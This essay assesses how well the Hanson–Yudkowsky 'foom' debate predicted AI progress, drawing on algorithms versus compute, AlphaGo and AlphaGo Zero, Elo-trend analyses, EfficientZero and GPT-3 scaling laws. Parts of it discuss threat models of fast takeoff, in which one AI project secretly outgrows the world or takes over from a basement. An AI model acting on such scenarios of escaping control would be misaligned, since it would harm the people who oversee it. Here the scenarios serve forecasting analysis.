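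Yudkowsky has a better defense here than the verdict suggests. Averaging weights works mainly for models that share a starting point, so if two language models were trained separately, their knowledge can't simply be merged. Companies often train their next large model from scratch, discarding much of what the old one learned. The most practical way to pass knowledge between unrelated models is to train one on the other's output, which is more like teaching than copying. Hanson was therefore right that designs would converge and that sharing would become common, but Yudkowsky was partly right about how hard it is to transfer knowledge between separately trained models.

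Hanson was more clearly right about whether improvements in method would spread between projects. Yudkowsky predicted that if AGI projects remained as different from each other as they were in 2008, improvements an AI made to itself would not spread to other projects. By 2011 he accepted that chess programs had benefited from shared techniques, but he kept his general view. Since then, better ways to train transformers have usually helped with speech, images and text alike, and better chips have helped everyone who could buy them. Secrecy has limited this spread. In 2011 Yudkowsky raised the possibility that AI projects would behave like financial firms that hide their best ideas, and the leading companies now publish much less about their methods than they did in the 2010s. But the companies chose to publish less, whereas his main argument was about technical barriers.

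### Algorithms against computing power

In a December 2008 comment, Yudkowsky suspected that someone could build a mind about as capable as a human one on a desktop computer from that year, or maybe even one from 1996. He thought a superintelligent designer could probably do it with a substantially smaller computer. As in 2001, he blamed slow neurons for much of the brain's inefficiency, and he thought evolution had designed the brain badly. He called this a rough estimate with "no real numbers behind it".

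A 1996 desktop ran at around 200 million cycles a second. By the estimate in his email from that year, this was several hundred million times slower than the brain.

He was just as sure about the method. When someone asked him in conversation whether he was using neural networks, he answered "emphatically not". In the same post he listed five plans that let people believe they could build AI without understanding intelligence. One was to buy a computer as powerful as the brain and run the best available neural networks on it. Another was to enter a huge number of facts, as Cyc did. He conceded that two of the five, copying the brain in detail and repeating evolution on a computer, would eventually work with enough resources. He did not say the same for big neural networks, the plan that most resembles what companies later did.

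Hanson wrote less about hardware, but in a later contribution quoted by 1a3orn he said that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to "implement old methods more vigorously". That fairly describes AlexNet, whose creators ran an existing kind of neural network on graphics chips, which let them train a much larger version in about a week. From 2012 to 2020, the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled roughly every six months, a total increase of about 65,000 times. Yudkowsky's view gave little reason to expect that companies would keep paying for this or that it would work.

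In *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel also judged that Hanson's side fits the record better, because huge amounts of computing power and data have been central to recent progress. He suspected that Yudkowsky had been too influenced by the AI of the time, which was closer to ordinary programming, and so expected progress to come from writing better code. Garfinkel listed this among his "somewhat disputable" examples because nobody yet knows how AGI will arrive.

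Algorithms have still mattered a great deal. In the Epoch data that Crox used to correct the biological anchors model, better algorithms accounted for nearly half of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky was wrong to treat large amounts of computing power as optional, because developers have so far needed both computing power and better algorithms.

The desktop claim is almost impossible to refute, because it concerns what some ideal program could do. Running a finished model also takes far less computing power than training it, so small machines can now do things that once required large ones. Yudkowsky has since said that recent results depended on huge compute because of the researchers' limitations, not because computer science requires it. He may be right, but a forecast of AI progress has to account for what existing researchers can do, and in that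 case his error was to expect too much of them.

In 2008, Yudkowsky described two outcomes that would count against him. In the first, programmers with only partial insight build a mind that does many tasks well but cannot redesign itself. They improve it fairly smoothly, perhaps to average human ability, and it either already uses enormous amounts of hardware or gains little from more. Yudkowsky considered this less likely than a sudden takeoff and said it would be "a hit against me to some degree". Apart from the suggestion that more hardware might not help, the description fits the language models of the early 2020s well. In the second outcome, which his theory should not allow at all, programmers push such a mind past the smartest humans and it keeps improving smoothly, without an intelligence explosion. Evidence on this second outcome is still coming in, as companies begin to use AI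 in their own research.

### Few insights or many, and what people already know

In 2011 Yudkowsky estimated how much was missing from the theory of intelligence by looking at a reference work on cognitive science and a textbook on probabilistic reasoning. He counted the textbook's account of cause and effect as one insight and guessed that AI needed about ten more of that size. He said the number was definitely not one or a thousand, and probably not a hundred. When Hanson objected that a takeover from a basement would require many powerful new design ideas, Yudkowsky said that one or two might be enough.

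Hanson thought that a few insights were large but most were small. 1a3orn thinks recent progress looks more like this, and cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through a hundred little things. The case for Yudkowsky is that the transformer is a fairly simple idea, and that much of the later progress came from making transformers bigger. A historian could find a few insights or thousands in the same decade, depending on what counts as one. Neither man gave a rule for counting, so this claim has no clear winner.

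The practical conclusion Yudkowsky drew from it has proved less accurate. He expected a small team to profit from a few insights because others would not have them. But Google published the transformer, and OpenAI used it to build the GPT series. Having the idea was not enough to stay ahead, and using it fully took far more money than a basement team could raise.

The two also disagreed about how much an AI would need from human civilization. Hanson argued that people with better brains, left in a forest with none of our inherited knowledge, would still lose to us, and that a machine would somehow have to acquire the "vast human content heritage". Yudkowsky thought that a good enough design could get by with much less, since humans had outcompeted animals whose instincts had been developing for far longer.

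Language models seem to support Hanson's view, because developers train them on a large share of everything people have written. 1a3orn notes that the paper for PaLM 2, a Google language model, credits 18 people with work on data, more than it credits with designing the network. The usual example for Yudkowsky's view is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games.

But in Yudkowsky's basement scenario, the AI reads the Internet rather than rediscovering everything, and he listed "a huge pool of e-data" among the things that would be enough to teach an AI. He expected the knowledge to be easy to absorb once the design was right, while Hanson did not expect a general learning program to absorb it from ordinary text. Companies did get most of the way by feeding text to a general learning program, as Yudkowsky's scenario suggests. But they needed a vast amount of the human content that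 Hanson emphasized, so it seems fair to call this a draw.

### The total, and objections to it

1a3orn concluded that Hanson did a little better overall. The result could range from a tie to a large win for Hanson, depending on how much weight each question gets. 1a3orn gave more weight to computing power than to Cyc, which is reasonable because computing power has shaped the whole industry, while Cyc was one project.

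The post also drew a lesson about method. Hanson insisted on using ideas that had already yielded successful predictions elsewhere, and standard economic reasoning led him to expect AI designs to converge and improvements to spread. Yudkowsky built his own theory from facts about brains and evolution, which led him to the wrong conclusion about hardware. The contrast is suggestive, but the sample is tiny. The two questions about sharing are also closely related, because both depend largely on whether AI designs would converge. If they count as one, Hanson has two clear wins, and Yudkowsky has one clear win and one weak one.

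A more serious objection is that Hanson's view would not have led anyone to expect deep learning. He wrote that creating human-level intelligence "by just feeding raw data into the right math-inspired architecture is ...". His admiration for Cyc fits with this, since he expected progress to come from people patiently accumulating content in many areas. Someone who shared his view would have expected heavy use of hardware but would have been astonished to see one kind of network learn translation, programming and chemistry from text. Garfinkel, who thinks Hanson had the stronger argument overall, agrees that Hanson was clearly not thinking of anything like deep learning.

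Yudkowsky came closer than Hanson on how general AI systems would be. He thought Hanson expected many specialized AIs, none able to do everything a person can, and compared this to an economy that can make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. He argued that a program able to replace a human in a job such as biology research would have to be able to learn many other jobs. Current models cover a very wide range of subjects, though they gained this general ability well before they could fully replace a human researcher. People separately dispute whether he also predicted that such systems would be simple.

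Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed in 2008 that machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk and would probably arrive within a century. Both were far ahead of ordinary opinion, so Yudkowsky's advantage over Hanson on the importance of AI is smaller than his admirers suggest. Yudkowsky does deserve extra credit for expecting machine intelligence to come from AI research, when Hanson had slightly more hope for brain scanning.

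Garfinkel's complaint about Yudkowsky's confidence also needs a correction. Garfinkel presents him as suggesting that economic output could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week, once an AI had nanotechnology. In the exchange Garfinkel cites, Yudkowsky said that this figure did not sound right, except perhaps for the final stage. He proposed some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement before nanotechnology, and more after that. This is still an extreme forecast, and the evidence from chimpanzees and genome size supported it only weakly.

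### Has one project outrun the rest?

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street, where the audience voted on whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate more of the world than the first movers in farming or industry had. Hanson argued that the first movers' advantage had been shrinking over time. Early humans displaced their rivals almost completely. Farming spread about equally through the first farmers expanding and through their neighbors copying them, and the regions that industrialized first still depended on trade with others. He attributed much of this decline to information leaks and shared standards, which make it easier to catch up.

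The race between AI companies so far looks more like Hanson's account. Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score, shows roughly who is ahead. The lead has changed hands repeatedly since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no company has pulled permanently ahead of its rivals. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, were about four months behind the best models in 2026. Publishing such a model gives away the learned content that Yudkowsky thought would be very hard to trade.

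Hanson's prediction has not fully come true either. A handful of very large companies do most of the frontier work, and small firms mostly build on what they produce. AI development is therefore much more concentrated than it would be in an economy where everyone contributes improvements, though these companies are also very different from a small team working in a basement.

A four-month gap is also small only at the current pace. Suppose that capability doubles every $T$ months and that a follower stays four months behind. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

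$$2^{4/T}.$$

A four-month lead puts the leader 26% ahead if capability doubles every year, 16 times ahead if it doubles every month, and more than 100,000 times ahead if it doubles every week. Hanson expected the last two rates for the economy in its next growth mode. At that speed, followers would have to copy much faster than they do now to prevent a single winner. In a two-year takeoff, by contrast, a rival four months behind would begin its own takeoff when the leader was only a sixth of the way through. Yudkowsky maintained in 2008 that his argument would still hold if takeoff took two years. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project could keep its work secret for that long, but this is harder to imagine for companies that sell access to their models.

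Years of close competition are therefore good evidence against Yudkowsky's account of how projects develop before takeoff, but weaker evidence about takeoff itself. The probabilities Hanson gave in 2008 support the same conclusion. A forecaster who said 1% beats one who said 10% by only about 0.14 bits if a single AI never makes the sudden jump, but loses by 3.3 bits if one does.

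## Game-playing AI: what AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero were said to show

In their 2008 debate, Yudkowsky and Hanson drew mostly on brains, cities and economic history, because no AI of the time was capable enough to test their views. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat one of the world's best Go players. In 2017 its successor, AlphaGo Zero, became much stronger than AlphaGo without studying any human games. Yudkowsky counted both programs as evidence for his side of the debate.

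Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. A typical position allows about 250 moves, compared with about 35 in chess, so the brute-force search that had worked for chess programs worked badly for Go.

### What Yudkowsky said before and during the match

Nobody can verify the 2005 party remark about Go as a sign of progress towards AGI. Yudkowsky first reacted in writing on 27 January 2016, when DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 the previous October. He wrote that this was a sign that time was short, unlike Deep Blue and robotic cars. He added that he had already said in private conversation that above-trend Go play by a neural network would be a warning sign, but nobody can verify that either.

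The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to spread concern about AI, noted in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that Go programs were gaining about one amateur rank, or dan, a year. He said that at this rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade, but they did so in about three years.

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (October 2017), Yudkowsky admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. He later recalled that superforecasters, people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee Sedol, and that he had bet the same way. A reader looked up the public forecasts from just before the match and found 65% on Good Judgment Open and 64% on Metaculus. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant superforecasters in particular. If his own estimate was 20%, the public forecasts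 scored about 1.7 bits better than his on a logarithmic scoring rule.

He did better at interpreting the result. In the January post he inferred that human intelligence was "not that complicated" and that existing algorithms were touching on its foundations. He had once dismissed neural networks, so this was a considerable change, and the inference has held up well. He also suggested that the next sign might be a similar jump in machines' ability to write programs. AI did become good at programming within the decade, but he gave no date or measure for scoring the suggestion.

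Lee, who held 18 international titles, played five games against AlphaGo in Seoul in March 2016. As AlphaGo was winning the third, Yudkowsky argued in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016) that Lee was probably far outclassed. Professional commentators had thought the games were close, but AlphaGo chose moves to maximize its probability of winning, whatever the margin, so a position could look balanced when Lee had almost no chance. If an expert thought AlphaGo had made a mistake, Yudkowsky would assume that the expert was wrong.

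Lee then won the fourth game after losing the first three (Fortune, 2016). Yudkowsky added a note calling his post "at least partially invalidated" and said that AlphaGo's loss had surprised him. He now thought AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", and that machines might remain better than people but still beatable for longer than he had expected. AlphaGo won the last game and the match, 4–1. Yudkowsky's correction has held up better than his original post. In 2023 an amateur repeatedly beat a Go program much stronger than AlphaGo, using a weakness that researchers had found by training another program to attack it.

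Yudkowsky also made a scorable forecast during the first game, tweeting that a 3–2 win for either player would surprise him most. He thought it unlikely that DeepMind had happened to schedule the match just when its program was Lee's equal. The 4–1 result fits his forecast but is only weak evidence of forecasting skill. A forecaster with no idea who was stronger could treat every number of wins from zero to five as equally likely, which gives a two-thirds probability of a margin wider than 3–2. Even if Yudkowsky had been certain of a wider margin, he would have outscored that forecaster by only about 0.6 bits.

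Yudkowsky reasoned from a more general claim that AI passes through the human range of ability very quickly. He joked that AI had been about as good as the best Go players for "a week in late January". Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, found that programs took more than thirty years to go from human beginner level to surpassing the best players. Both can be right, because people watching the whole range had decades of warning, while Yudkowsky was talking about the very top of it, which AlphaGo did cross in months.

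### How the two programs worked

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. It had two main neural networks. The *policy network* assigned a probability to each possible move in a position. The team trained it on about 30 million positions from games between people on an online server, until it correctly predicted the human player's move 57% of the time. They then had a copy play against earlier versions of itself and adjusted it to make winning moves more likely. The *value network* learned from self-play games like these to estimate who would win from a given position.

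During a game, AlphaGo combined the networks in a *tree search*. It explored the continuations that the policy network rated as promising, and evaluated the resulting positions with the value network and by quickly playing out the rest of the game. The network that only imitated people worked better for suggesting moves in this search than the stronger one trained by self-play, presumably because people consider a wider variety of good moves.

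AlphaGo Zero was simpler. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, used one network in place of two, gave it only the positions of the stones as input and dropped the quick playouts. They used no human games. The program started with random moves and improved in a loop. Its network suggested moves, and a search looked ahead and usually found better ones. The team then trained the network to match the search's choices and to predict the winner, which made the next round of searching stronger. Training minimized the quantity

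$$(z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

Here $z$ is the result of the game (+1 or −1) and $v$ is the network's prediction of it, so the first term penalizes wrong predictions. The second term penalizes differences between the network's move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and the search's probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. The last term keeps the network's parameters $\theta$ small.

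After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee. After three days, it beat that version by 100 games to nil. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had guessed during the Lee match that learning from scratch might take a few months.

Training AlphaGo Zero took far more computing power than the four TPUs, Google's own AI chips, that people often cite. It used four to play, while the version that beat Lee had used 48. In three days of training, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself, with about 0.4 seconds of search per move. If a game lasts about 200 moves, that adds up to roughly twelve years of searching, so about 1,500 searches must have been running at once. Training took only three days partly because Google had so much hardware.

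### Yudkowsky's argument and Hanson's reply

In October 2017 Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero supported his position over Hanson's in three ways. One was that it learned without the openings and tactics people had developed over centuries, and became stronger than earlier versions of AlphaGo. As he understood Hanson, the knowledge people have built up in each field should prevent an AI from improving rapidly in many fields at once.

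DeepMind's tests support part of this. When the team trained the same kind of network to predict human moves, the self-taught version overtook it within a day. But DeepMind also built AlphaGo Master, which used nearly the same method as AlphaGo Zero but still learned from human games. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four, AlphaGo Zero was 1,446 points above the version that beat Lee, and Master was 1,119 points above that version. Most of the improvement therefore came from a better method rather than from removing the human games.

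This still supports Yudkowsky, who thought design mattered more than Hanson allowed. Silver and colleagues found that merging the two networks gained about 600 points, and that using a residual network, a newer type, gained about 600 more. But residual networks came from research on image recognition, so DeepMind also benefited from the kind of sharing between projects that Hanson expected.

Yudkowsky also pointed to DeepMind's lead, since Hanson had not expected any single laboratory to get far ahead. In his post during the Lee match, Yudkowsky had already argued that DeepMind did not trade with the companies that sold Go programs and mostly started over, although it reused the tree search they all relied on. This is a fair description of how DeepMind got ahead, but its lead did not last long, because it published its methods and volunteers soon used them to train a free program that was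 also superhuman. Yudkowsky had noted that DeepMind could publish because the world was not at stake.

Finally, Yudkowsky pointed to the speed of progress. Go programs had never come close to beating a professional, and within two years they were so strong that DeepMind was losing interest in the contest. This looked to him like FOOM, even without self-improvement.

He expected the objection that Go is a closed system in which a program can practice against itself without limit. He answered that people also had all the rules and still needed centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in three days. If his opponents thought the real world contained facts an AI could not learn quickly, he wanted them to write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

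Hanson replied that the question was whether one AI system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data. AlphaGo Zero was one more, and he saw no reason to think it was the last tool needed for AI that broad, or close to the last. Most practical software combines simple tools in complicated ways, and in his experience managing that complexity was the hard part. He expected the same to be true of AI as broad as the economy.

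Hanson was right that the result was narrow, because the method needed exact rules, a clear winner and millions of practice games, which hardly any job provides. But he was wrong to treat it as almost no evidence. Commenters pointed out that AlphaGo Zero had improved by replacing a complicated combination of parts with a simpler system, the opposite of what he said usually happens. One commenter who leaned towards Hanson's view said he would change his mind if AI systems kept getting more capable without getting more complicated. One example could not establish that trend, but it was a reason to expect it. In his reply, Hanson also repeated his estimate that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress, which now looks much too slow.

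### How large the jump was

Christiano challenged Yudkowsky's reading of AlphaGo in a recorded discussion with him and Cotra in September 2021. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year before DeepMind's programs appeared. The table uses this rate to convert the ratings of DeepMind's programs into years of earlier progress.

| Program | Date | Elo rating | Years of earlier progress above Crazy Stone |
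| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zen | 2015 | 1,888 | – |
| Crazy Stone | 2015 | 1,929 | 0 |
| AlphaGo on one machine | October 2015 | 2,890 | 5 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | October 2015 | 3,140 | 6 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | 9 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 15 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days of training | October 2017 | 5,185 | 16 |

In January 2016 Yudkowsky said, citing DeepMind's paper, that the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was at least a decade ahead of the trend. The paper says only that people had thought such a win was at least a decade away. Judging by the ratings of Go programs, that version was about six years ahead of the trend.

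Even six may be too many. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, written just before the Lee match, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage looked at how much of the improvement came from hardware. He noted that the strongest version DeepMind tested ran on 280 graphics chips, while Crazy Stone used none. The weakest version, with a single graphics chip, was rated at about 2,200, little more than one year of progress above Crazy Stone. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, while rival programs had one or two. Not everyone had expected a long wait. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend and predicted superhuman Go in four years, which was one year too early.

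Christiano took his rate of progress for Go programs, one stone a year, from a report published by Yudkowsky's institute. (A stone of handicap is worth about one amateur rank.) *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) had found that improvements in the fields it covered were mostly small and formed fairly smooth curves. By 2012 the best programs were at the fourth or fifth amateur dan. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui less than four years later was four or five stones stronger, and Christiano attributed one of those stones to extra computing power. On this reading, AlphaGo was at most about a year ahead of the earlier trend.

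Yudkowsky objected that going from strong amateur to top professional was a huge leap to make in four years, and suspected that somebody had chosen to measure in stones because it made the past look predictable. Christiano answered that the graph dated from before AlphaGo and that the stones he used were just fixed amounts of Elo.

But he agreed that the later programs were ahead of the trend, and at first he put the best of them five or six years ahead. He then recalculated using Elo ratings and found it 3,200 points above the programs of 2012. That amounted to sixteen years of progress in five, or eleven years ahead. After allowing for faster hardware and for self-play exaggerating rating differences, he settled on about ten. Crazy Stone's 2015 rating is also about 3,200 points below AlphaGo Zero's, so counting from 2015 gives sixteen years of progress in two, or fourteen years ahead. The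 answers differ because Go programs improved slowly between 2012 and 2015.

By the end, Yudkowsky and Christiano were not far apart on the size of the jump. If the whole series from 2015 to 2017 counts as one event, it amounted to roughly a decade of progress. Yudkowsky had exaggerated the first step, and Christiano had underestimated the total. The ratings rose in several steps over two years, so this was more a steep rise than a single jump. The wiki page *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* raises the question of whether progress was also sudden inside DeepMind, which can't be determined from the published versions.

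Christiano and Yudkowsky still disagreed about whether AGI would arrive in the same way. Christiano thought DeepMind could improve so fast because hardly anyone had spent money on Go before. In his view, large jumps are rare, and become rarer as a technology becomes important enough to attract investment. Chess, which had attracted more effort, fits this. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump of more than ten years' progress in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018, although those ratings leave out Deep Blue and DeepMind's own chess program. Yudkowsky thought the last step to AGI could easily come from an area that others had neglected. Christiano agreed that if AI's ability to improve AI developed the way these Go programs had, takeoff would be extremely fast.

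Christiano has the stronger argument because he can explain why AI performance jumped in Go but mostly did not in chess. Yudkowsky's view is compatible with both outcomes, but no one could have used it to predict which to expect.

### What later game systems add

If AlphaGo Zero's lesson was general, later systems should also have managed without human examples. Most did, but the hardest games were less clear.

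| System | Games | Did it learn from human games? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero (DeepMind, 2018) | Chess, shogi and Go | No |
| AlphaStar (DeepMind, 2019) | StarCraft II | Yes, before and during self-play |
| OpenAI Five (OpenAI, 2019) | Dota 2 | No, but people designed detailed rewards and scripted some choices |
| MuZero (DeepMind, 2019) | Chess, shogi, Go and Atari games | No, and it had to learn how each game behaves |
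| EfficientZero (2021) | Atari games | No |

AlphaZero used one method to play three board games, and Silver (2018) compared it with leading programs for each. This is evidence that the success did not depend on something peculiar to Go. MuZero went further by learning its own model of how each move changes the game.

StarCraft II and Dota 2 are fast video games in which players can't see everything their opponents do. They are closer to ordinary life than Go is, and pure self-play worked less well on them. In StarCraft II, AlphaStar began by imitating people, and human games continued to guide its training, because a program trying things at random seldom discovers a strategy that takes thousands of correct actions. OpenAI Five learned without human games and beat the Dota 2 world champions, but only in a restricted version of the game and after months of training on an enormous number of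 games. These results weaken Yudkowsky's dismissal of accumulated human skill, though human examples helped systems get started more than they limited how good the systems could become. Language models have since relied even more heavily on human text.

EfficientZero led to another argument, between Christiano and Yudkowsky, in November 2021. It learned each Atari game from about two hours of play, and its average score was 2.7 times the previous best. Yudkowsky thought this result, if true, falsified Christiano's view for modern AI, since he considered such systems the most important path to AGI. He wanted to know how much more practice earlier systems would have needed to reach the same level. The independent writer Gwern Branwen estimated about four times as much for the most efficient version of MuZero.

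Christiano suspected that the true factor was higher, but was not very surprised. He roughly estimated that efficiency on this test had improved by factors of about four and two in the previous two years, so another factor of four was not far from the trend. The record had belonged to a small academic group, not MuZero, and he thought that simply combining the two earlier methods would have beaten it. He argued that a result to which he had given perhaps a 10% chance could not refute him unless Yudkowsky also counted the tests on which nothing dramatic had happened.

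Yudkowsky then asked whether Christiano's view depended on AGI coming from the mainstream of the field, arguing that if a neglected area could jump this far, AGI might come from one too. Christiano agreed that it did. He predicted that whatever led to transformative AI would have more people and money behind it than language models had in 2021, and said that a major commercial application built on a clever idea in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view. So far the evidence favors him, since the most capable systems of the following years came from language modeling, which was already crowded in 2021 and has drawn far more investment since.

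## Language models: what pessimists expected from scaling

Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of a text, and its *loss* measures how badly it predicts. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported that the loss falls along a power law, a smooth and predictable curve, as a model gets more computing power, data and parameters. For the models of that year the curve was roughly

$$L = 2.57 \times C^{-0.048},$$

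where $C$ is the training compute in petaflop/s-days (one is the work a computer does in a day at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second). Ten times as much compute therefore cuts the loss by about 10%, and halving it takes nearly two million times as much. The curve doesn't show which skills a model will have at a given loss. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, landed about where the curve put it, but it could also pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which nobody had designed it to do.

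Branwen (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, explained why a small fall in loss can matter so much. A new model first learns how common each letter is, which takes its error from 8 bits per character to about 5. Learning vocabulary and simple word associations brings it down to around 2. The remaining mistakes are rare and hard to fix. A model that chose "he" or "she" at random for every named person would do less than 0.02 bits per character worse than one that always chose correctly, though any reader would notice the difference. People predict text at around 0.7 bits per character, and Branwen argued that a model could match them only by learning to follow causes, keep track of facts and work out what people are thinking.

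Branwen wrote that GPT-3 had cut GPT-2's loss in half. He seems to have compared a figure in bits with one in natural-logarithm units. Measured in the same units, the loss fell by only about a quarter. If so, GPT-3's new skills came from an even smaller improvement in prediction than he thought.

### Before GPT-2

In 2008 Yudkowsky dismissed the plan of running the best available neural networks on a computer as powerful as the brain. AlphaGo changed his opinion of neural networks in January 2016, but his posts about Go contain no forecast about programs that learn from text. In late 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether Yudkowsky had made any predictions, around 2008 to 2015, of what AI would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky answered, "Not especially that come to mind", and added that his model did not let him predict such things except in "a rare flash of predictability".

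So he made no predictions that can be scored for the years when deep learning took off, and he can't claim those years as a success either.

In a comment from the same period, he gave the credit to Demis Hassabis, for predicting that deep learning would work at all, and to Dario Amodei, for predicting that "stacking more layers", a joking name for building the same kind of network bigger, would produce GPT-2 and GPT-3 instead of petering out. Amodei worked at OpenAI when it built those models and now runs Anthropic. Ngo remembered that Christiano was also optimistic about language when Ngo visited OpenAI in the summer of 2018, but Ngo did not know how far the company's internal work on GPT-2 had got by then. Anyone at OpenAI who had already seen early results would deserve less credit for their forecast.

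Most people outside AI companies did no better than Yudkowsky, and many did worse. In *On being wrong about AI*, the computer scientist Aaronson recalls telling Yudkowsky that, for all he knew, civilization-altering AI was thousands of years away. Aaronson says he was wrong and goes over the mistake every day. In his defense, he says that Yudkowsky didn't expect the advances to come from pure scaling either, and seemed to think someone would discover a revolutionary "key" to AI. Aaronson is right about this, but it excuses only his failure to foresee how the advances would come. Yudkowsky was much closer on whether AI might matter within their lifetimes.

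### A pessimist who expected more scaling

Branwen takes the possibility of an AI catastrophe seriously. He wrote a short story about an AI takeover, and in *The Scaling Hypothesis* he called AI researchers' public reassurances about risk meaningless. But he and Yudkowsky drew very different lessons from GPT-3.

He distinguished a strong version of the scaling hypothesis from a weak one. In the strong version, which he attributed to OpenAI, researchers need one design that they can apply almost everywhere and keep enlarging. More sophisticated behavior then emerges because it is the easiest way for the network to do well on many varied problems. He thought DeepMind held the weak version, in which researchers still have to invent equivalents of the brain's parts one by one, although each part will also improve with size. Yudkowsky's 2008 view was further from the strong version than DeepMind's,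 because he thought the right ideas would make great size unnecessary.

Branwen was highly skeptical of such claims between 2004 and 2010, when they struck him as numerology. In 2020 he wrote that he had been wrong and their advocates right. GPT-3 also surprised him. He had thought that gains from scaling were starting to slow and that further scaling might be hard to justify by about 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3 had 175 billion and showed no sign of a slowdown. He therefore gets no credit for predicting GPT-3, but he gets some for what he concluded from it at a time when he thought most researchers were ignoring it.

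Branwen's main forecast was that models could usefully grow to trillions of parameters, and that a further hundredfold or thousandfold increase in training was affordable. This was far from the consensus at the time, but it has held up well. *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, a LessWrong post written by a well-informed skeptic after GPT-3, predicted that people would make wonderful things with bigger models but that the models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. According to the post, they would get better at producing text that sounded like abstract reasoning, and little would come of it. The systems of 2026 would have badly surprised a reader who believed this post, but not one who believed Branwen.

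Some of Branwen's other statements are harder to score. He estimated by eye that models would beat tests such as WinoGrande, which checks common sense by asking what a pronoun refers to, by the time they had ten trillion parameters. Most leading companies have since stopped publishing parameter counts, so outsiders cannot check whether their models have reached that size. He also wrote that he did not know which new abilities a larger model would have, and that as far as he knew nobody else did. This was consistent with his view that skills, unlike loss, are unpredictable, but it leaves no forecast about skills to grade.

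Branwen wrongly considered it unlikely that many organizations would change their research philosophy because of GPT-3, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". In a May 2022 follow-up, he reported that several organizations had built their own versions of GPT-3 and that DeepMind and Google Brain were making scale a priority. Christiano's rule that money follows anything that works would have led him to a better forecast. Branwen also reported in the follow-up that the scaling curves had still not bent.

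### What Yudkowsky made of GPT-3

Yudkowsky was less impressed. In late 2021 Ngo asked him how strongly GPT-3 favored Christiano's view over his own. Yudkowsky said it was some evidence for "the Dario viewpoint", because Dario Amodei had made something like an advance prediction, and that this viewpoint seemed close to Christiano's. GPT-3 did not convince him that the same design could reach human-equivalent performance if scaled to 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters and trained on 10<sup>13</sup> samples. He said he had specific ideas about how to reach AGI that went beyond adding layers, but he would not describe them because he thought publishing a correct theory of AGI would be harmful.

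On the figures he gave, a run of that size would take about 10<sup>29</sup> operations, roughly 300,000 times as many as GPT-3 took. No publicly known training run has been that large, so strictly speaking nobody has tested what he doubted. He also gave no probability, and a statement that some evidence is "not enough" to persuade him can't turn out false.

Ngo pressed Yudkowsky for a more testable claim. He argued that even the least able people have the general intelligence that Yudkowsky thought chimpanzees lack. If AI without much general intelligence could surpass these people at scientific research, it would be odd for its progress to stop in the narrow gap between them and Einstein. Yudkowsky replied that he suspected such AI would stop improving before it reached even the bottom of the human range, which Ngo called a strong prediction.

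Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 was far less intelligent than a person at the tenth percentile. He said it was better read but had "a subhumanly shallow kind of thinking", and that a well-paid adult at that level could learn to write better nonsense about economics than GPT-3 did. Ngo suggested having people study an introductory economics textbook for a month and then compete with GPT-3 at answering questions. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 had not learned from textbooks, and said a fair test would have people read a thousand Reddit arguments about inflation and then write their own. When Ngo asked whether 0.5%, 5% or 50% of people would win his version, Yudkowsky gave no number.

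Ngo also asked what would follow if later models could debate an economics professor competently. Yudkowsky said that a model could do this by paraphrasing arguments it had read, without being able to do any science. On that view, almost no conversation with a language model, however impressive, would count against his theory, and Ngo pointed out that this made it hard to find tests on which they disagreed. Soares suggested that the real disagreement was about how useful the "shallow" abilities would become before anything dangerous happened. This is a better question, because people can measure usefulness without first agreeing on what general intelligence is.

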